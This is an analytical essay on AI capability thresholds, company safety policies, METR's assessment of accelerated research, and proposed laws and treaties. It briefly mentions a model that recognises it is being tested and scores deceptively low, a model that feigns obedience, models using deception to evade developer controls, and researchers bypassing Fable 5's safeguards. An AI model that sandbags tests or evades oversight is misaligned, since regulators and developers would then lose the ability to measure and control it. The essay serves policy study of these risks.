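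Emergency suspensions of rules are hard to end. In March 2020 the European Union let all its members depart from its budget rules because of the pandemic. It kept the exemption until the end of 2023, partly because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 more than half the members obtained another exemption, for defence spending, lasting up to four years. Each exemption was defensible, but together they allowed many governments to exceed the normal limits for most of a decade.

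### Keeping the exception from swallowing the rule

Governments tend to use whichever exit is easiest. World Trade Organization members use anti-dumping duties far more often than the emergency clause, partly because the duties don't require them to compensate their trading partners. Making one exit harder to use therefore does little good if another stays easy.

The fisheries clause limits abuse by requiring evidence before the parties discuss what to do. Scientists publish the tested range beforehand, so a government that dislikes its quota can't just call the year exceptional. A finding that the year is exceptional can also lead to a smaller catch, which makes the clause less attractive to governments that want a larger one than a clause that could only loosen the rule. The final step is the weakest, because the commission's members still decide what to do with the advice and have fishing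 fleets of their own.

Two further limits would make a suspension safer. It should end on a fixed date unless the parties vote to renew it, with each renewal harder to obtain than the last. A fallback measure, such as the last catch limit reduced by a fifth, should also apply while the response is suspended. Without these limits, a party would gain by prolonging a dispute over the facts.

An AI rule needs the same provisions, because regulators can't list every dangerous capability in advance. Suppose a regulator restricts models that score above 60 on a test of how much they can help someone build biological weapons. The regulator validated the test on models that could not tell they were being tested. A new model scores 40 but can tell. The test has not been validated on models that can do this, so the low score is weak evidence of safety. An exceptional-circumstances clause could limit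 access to the model for 30 days while an independent laboratory designs a better test.

The clause should also allow a restriction to be lifted if the test is found to exaggerate the danger, but only after the laboratory publishes its finding. A company's claim that a competitor is about to release a similar model would not qualify, because it is not evidence of whether the test still works. If governments want to allow an exit for competitive reasons, they should write a separate clause that states what anyone using it must give in return and when it expires.

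## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds

Companies have used AI capability thresholds for longer than governments have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tested their models against written thresholds since 2023 or 2024, and some models have now reached them. The people who developed the idea meant company policies as prototypes for regulation, so the companies' experience is the best available evidence of how a government's version might work.

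### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment works through the example of a model that could give expert advice to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have that expertise and fewer still want to misuse it, but a capable enough model would make it available to everyone with access.

Karnofsky sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, by imagining a malicious person who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

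The developer of such a model must then ensure that users who try hard to get this advice reliably fail, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. The first safeguard is useless without the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't ensure both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model getting close to this capability.

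Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can allow that. Researchers can instead have novices work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the model to find out which advice helps most. The cheapest and most common test is a set of written questions. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole job, so a low score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed it.

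Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards due when tests show that a model is near the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it aimed for a buffer of sixfold growth. If a model reached the warning level just after one test, its effective compute could still grow another 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) after the next test before using up the buffer. This assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute.

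Karnofsky expected more companies to publish voluntary commitments over the next year or two and learn which ones were practical. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and perhaps as soon as two years later policymakers could turn the proven parts into regulation. After the primer, Karnofsky (2024) discussed other possible tripwires. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published the same month, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should release early versions of their safety practices and improve them, as they do with products.

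He acknowledged that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and might not be ready if AI advanced quickly. He also acknowledged that nobody could ever fully rule out that a model had a dangerous ability. Voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, he said, and a company that kept its promise could fall behind one that had made none.

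Karnofsky accepted an escape clause for this last problem. A company could stop keeping its commitments if someone who didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. METR, which evaluates AI models, had suggested stricter wording, under which the company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. That admission would be embarrassing enough to discourage routine use of the clause, a deterrent that Karnofsky's shorter version lacks.

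### The biological threshold in 2025

Anthropic was the first to act on a threshold of this kind. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for "ASL-3", the third of its AI safety levels. The company could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it was. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

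Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about such weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" risk as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for biological weapons, and took extra precautions.

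This is how Karnofsky's buffer was supposed to work. The companies acted on a fairly low probability of danger, which makes sense because missing a biological threat could be catastrophic, while an unnecessary classifier mostly inconveniences biologists. Acting was also easier because all three could add the safeguards and keep selling the product.

But Anthropic had changed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. The change is defensible, because such insiders are very hard to stop and the standard was aimed mainly at criminals and terrorists. Still, the timing makes it look as if the company adjusted the requirement to what it could achieve by the release date.

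### How the promises changed

The table compares each company's first policy with its main later revisions.

| Company | First promise | Later promise | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | 2026: publish safety plans and risk reports, and delay development only in limited circumstances | A company that paused alone would leave less careful ones in front |
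| OpenAI | 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards, and stop developing any above "high" | 2025: release "High" models once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, with room to relax this if a rival does not match it | Clearer categories and a changing industry |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protocols, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: a recommended security level for each threshold, and safety reviews before some internal uses | Better understanding of the risks, and the need for other companies to act too |

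Anthropic revised its policy most often. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI-automated research into two, one for AI that could match an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own. According to TIME magazine, the new version of its policy commits the company to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security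 requirements by itself. The policy now separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change in a personal post that day, and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He is not a neutral judge, since he joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He thought the old policy had worked well in forcing the company to build its ASL-3 safeguards, but that some other requirements were distorting its safety work. His support for the change is consistent with his 2024 view that early commitments were experiments. It is harder to reconcile with the pause, which was the part of the original idea that gave companies a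 reason to have the safeguards ready.

OpenAI's 2025 revision changed less than it may appear from the table, because the first version already allowed the company to release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". Two other changes mattered more. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would address it through its usage rules instead. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, which is close to METR's suggestion.

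A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a rule's wording can matter. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that its framework required. OpenAI, which had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the rule itself, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

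Google DeepMind's policy became more specific. Its 2024 framework named thresholds but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, as Karnofsky pointed out at the time. The February 2025 version recommended a security level for each threshold, and the September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. But the company warned that it might follow the framework only if other developers adopted something similar.

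### Measuring AI-accelerated research

The threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to handle than the biological one. A company can use a classifier to block questions about a virus, but the danger from AI-accelerated research comes from the company's own use of its models, which is also how it hopes to stay ahead of competitors.

It has also been difficult to measure whether a model has reached a threshold. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. When METR reviewed the argument in May, it found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the summary had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because other evidence, including METR's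 own tests, showed that the model could not do the research.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets out two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

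Doubling progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, and Cotra works out roughly how much. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, then

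rate of new methods ∝ √(L × C).

With C unchanged, the labour supply must therefore rise by a factor of about 4 to 9 (the square of 2 to 3). Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the figure today at around 10, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier given a guess of only about 1.55. A company could therefore report a large gain in productivity and still be well below the threshold.

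### METR's assessment in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most thorough outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

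METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Calculation | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
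| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been only about 1.2 times the old one, on the main estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But the evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

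Outsiders can check only part of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

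The threshold is a factor of 2, and the confidence interval extends well below and well above it. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's models of 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in August that the acceleration was below 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the company's report implied 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, read the November assessment and concluded that the company apparently had crossed it.

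### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models.

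These statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the research. Allowing the company to act on an expectation is also good design. Benchmark scores show faster research only after it has produced a model, much as a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. A forecast can give earlier warning, as it did for the floods in Bangladesh.

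Bangladesh's river forecasts, though, came from an agency with no stake in the result, and Hassan could test the triggers against three decades of records. Anthropic made its own forecast and has not published it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company that wanted to delay the finding could also have withheld a forecast that supported delay.

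### What Anthropic did next

The policy already listed what Anthropic planned to do at this point. The company would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would carry out ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and try to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding holes in its safeguards. It would describe its progress in externally reviewed risk reports.

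These are plans for work, not conditions the company must meet before it continues. On 10 November, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

Twenty days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

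Six weeks is a significant delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lotz reports no link between the delay and the threshold, though the same worries may have led to both. Anthropic's policy did not require a delay on reaching the threshold, so no one could have predicted the six weeks from it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its work in 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules and was taking a two-week pause from some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs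 without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Neither pause seems to have followed from a capability threshold. The 2025 framework called for halting development if a model reached the "Critical" level before OpenAI had adequate safeguards. The September pause followed an incident, and OpenAI then decided for itself how long to stop and what to fix, so the pause was closer to a voluntary safety stop than to an if-then commitment.

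Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026, when it limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. The company said its scaling policy did not require the limits. So the most expensive acts of restraint in 2026 were all decisions the companies made at the time, and the written triggers did not produce them. That counts in favour of the people who made those decisions, but a different management might have chosen otherwise.

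### Broken promises or early experiments

Critics think the companies moved or reinterpreted thresholds as their models approached them. The timing gives this view some support. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard took effect, and it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not less than nine months before announcing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

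*Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that companies should pause now. People writing a commitment in 2020, it reasons, would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and models have since shown it. The argument is a useful check on how far people's standards have drifted, but a condition written in 2020 could also have been a bad one. A model that feigns obedience in an experiment is a warning. Whether it justifies stopping all development depends on what the model can do and how well its developer can control it.

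Karnofsky had warned in advance that the early policies would need rewriting, so a revision is not by itself a broken promise. The companies' classifiers and security controls were much stronger in 2025 than in 2023, and METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 would have been hard to imagine in 2023. Anthropic also declared its research threshold met when the evidence would have let it wait. However, it was about to sell shares, and a company in that position has legal reasons to disclose known risks.

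The defenders are more convincing about biological weapons, because companies strengthened their safeguards at that threshold, where they could do so without withdrawing a product. Accelerated research fits the critics' case better, since the original response would have been far more burdensome for the companies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate research required at least enough security to stop theft by hostile states, and the company had promised to pause if it couldn't comply. Anthropic replaced that response before having to carry it out, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

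The new version is better in one respect, because Anthropic can declare the threshold met before such a model exists. But it requires much less of the company. The six-week delay was partly meant to protect the weights, as the old requirement was, but Anthropic can decide for itself when the protection is good enough. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in his primer and concluded that regulators should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

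## Government rules and treaties proposed for AI capabilities

Governments have begun to write rules of the kind Karnofsky had in mind, but the best-known ones in force only require companies to test their models and report problems. Several proposed laws and treaties would go further by blocking dangerous models.

### Rules in force

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest threshold. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer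 to restrict or withdraw the model.

Officials can make exceptions to the computing-power threshold in either direction. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky, though someone must first notice that model. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specify what the state must do after it is notified.

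The federal government has only a voluntary system. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for officials to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it evenly.

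### Reports that come after the harm

The European and Californian laws both define the incidents that companies must report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that most of these definitions apply only once harm has happened. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only if it leads to real harm, such as an injury. But a company that loses its weights rarely sees what the thieves do with them, and by the time anyone gets hurt it may be too late to contain the model. One clause of SB 53, which covers models that use deception to get around their developer's controls, can apply before harm happens. The EU's voluntary code of practice also helps, because its signatories promise to report a theft of weights within five days.

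Public health has a better rule. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a country must report any case of smallpox, even a single one.

The AI definitions also treat each incident separately. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. One such image might count as a minor incident, but together they did severe harm. European financial rules address this problem by requiring banks to add up computer failures that have the same cause.

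California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. This is a rule in Kaplow's terms, and it misses moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds. One of the EU's definitions of a reportable incident is a breach of legal duties "intended to protect fundamental rights", which Kaplow would call a standard. It is very hard to apply in a hurry, because a developer would need to settle a difficult legal question before it knew whether to file a report.

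### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government's most forceful action against an AI model followed no published trigger. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

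Anthropic later said the alarm came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, about two and a half weeks later. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only American organisations that the government had approved could use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers.

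This episode weakens the usual argument that triggers save time, because an official with broad powers acted within days of the release. But a trigger might have prevented the order's faults. Nobody had said in advance how serious a flaw had to be, so other companies could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn. The department also relied on its existing power over exports, so the restrictions depended on a user's nationality, even though an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw. It also published no condition for ending the restrictions.

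Four days before the order, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the new federal approach for relying on executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) described the order as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system. In a statement quoted in *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

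### Anthropic's plan for a blocking power

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes a federal law that would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The proposal covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

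The law would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The limits partly answer that accusation by exempting start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

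Deciding what counts as a "significant risk" takes judgement, so the blocking power would depend heavily on the evaluators. The developer would hire its own evaluator, as companies hire auditors, and an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wants governments to set standards for evaluators and to work with industry to make sure evaluators have funding and access. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random would remove more of the conflict of interest.

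### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five parts are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to pace the most advanced models. The law would extend the blocking power to training and a company's internal use of a model. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the pacing rules consist of capability thresholds. A company could not train or release a model that crossed a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

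The most original part of Amodei's proposal is the speed limit. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds its successor without people understanding what has changed.

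The waiting period has a large advantage as a trigger because it requires evidence only that the new model is much more capable, not that it is dangerous, so the rule still works if the safety tests are poor. It also gives evaluators two or three months to study the model before it influences the next one.

The difficulty is in the word "significantly". Suppose the law counted a model as significantly more capable if it scored at least 10 percent higher on some index. A company whose current model scores 100 could use the salami tactic by training one that scores 109 and then one that scores 118. Neither would have to wait, because each is less than 10 percent better than the last. The law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. The model that scores 118 would then count as 18 percent better and would have to wait.

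### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a short version of this rule, a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Safety and security research is exempt and can use a new model at once. The exemption makes sense, but a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities, and the company will decide how to classify it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait. Häggström calculates that if AI gets out of control after six more generations of models, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days.

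That is a generous assumption, because a company can carry on with its older models while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets smaller figures from a forecasting model. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

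### Critics on both sides

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and since the United States leads China by much less than that, he concludes that it needs an international agreement. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay whether or not its rivals do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he finds Anthropic's own standard of safety woefully inadequate.

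Other critics distrust Anthropic's role in calling for regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal got a cool reception outside the company. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. He also pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race.

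Karpf's point matters for the details of the waiting period. The leader keeps its whole lead if a rival that reaches the same level a month later also has to wait, but loses up to three months if the rival can start at once. A legislature should therefore decide whether rivals have to wait, instead of leaving that choice to the leading company.

### A treaty that caps training

National laws don't bind developers in other countries, so several researchers have drafted international agreements. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) to be fatal if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations.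 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Some models that anyone can already download took more than the proposed limit to train, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. A limit of about this size makes sense because a cheat with an unmonitored cluster could train a small model but not a large one. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need only two weeks to perform 10²² operations, but about four years to perform 10²⁴.

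The cap would weaken over time, because each year developers need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would take 81 times as many operations today. To hold capability steady, the council would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring starts. A single invention can weaken the cap much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself.

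Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They dislike the ban but think the cap is useless without it. The ban is also the hardest part of their proposal to verify, since a new training method can be written down in a notebook, but they argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

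*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has more detail on procedure. Its council has 15 members, each with one vote and no veto. A training run is automatically approved if the new agency doesn't respond to the request within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. An understaffed agency might therefore let through runs it had never examined.

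The head of the agency can lower a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A reverse vote would keep the lower threshold unless the council rejected it, which would be safer if members are slow to agree.

### Barten's conditional treaty

Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a less drastic treaty in TIME in 2024. Governments, including at least those of the US and China, would agree in advance to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. Their national AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point, and the signatories would check on each other. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten add a computing threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security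 and management. A network of the institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

As with if-then commitments, the condition makes this treaty easier for sceptics to sign than a ban. But the halt depends entirely on the institutes' finding, and the institutes belong to the governments that would have to stop. If the American institute found a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed, the treaty would need a rule for whose view counts.

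### Deciding which incidents need an international response

A smaller measure is for governments to agree on when an AI incident in one country should concern the others. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which would be more useful if both sides knew which incidents to report.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

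1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. It falls within the scope of the rules, which may exclude military uses.
3. It involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a loss of control by the developer. These go straight to an international response, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. It shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, at one of the top two levels on a five-level scale.
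6. Containing it requires several countries.
7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers may share.

The criteria determine whether to escalate an incident, send an alert or discard it. The researchers applied them to ten incidents. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI, sent alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. This seems odd because the criteria are meant to catch such weapons, but AI's part in the plot may have been too small or uncertain to count.

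The exercise shows that people can follow the criteria. It had no sample of ordinary software failures, so it could not measure how often they would raise a false alarm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that the evidence is often scattered. Some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

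Some harms never become an incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any such case triggered a response, responses would be constant. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an abnormal change instead, as banks do with fraud. The indicator should be the share of users affected, because the number affected would double if the number of users doubled, even if the product had become no more harmful.

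### Wagman's pact

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a pact in which the United States and China would agree on warning signs instead of negotiating how fast AI may advance. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

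| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | Response | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A training run above 10²⁴ operations, or banned research | A council led by the United States and China | A ban, with sanctions or stronger measures against violators | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews |
| Barten | AI too close to escaping control | National AI safety institutes | A halt to unsafe training | Signatories check each other |
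| Wagman | Agreed warning signs | The parties, using agreed indicators | Specified development slows or pauses | Imperfect checks that make cheating risky, partly through evaluators inside companies |
| Gomez and colleagues | An incident that meets the criteria | Whichever body adopts the criteria | International coordination or an alert | Data from developers, governments and journalists |

Wagman's pact is the closest of these proposals to a trigger as the term has been used so far, but it is an outline. A treaty text would have to add much more, as going through the design steps shows.

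The pact would spare the two governments from having to negotiate during an emergency, when reaching an agreement could take years. It would not make detection faster. METR had to work inside an American company to estimate how much the company's research had sped up, and the pact would require similar access in both countries.

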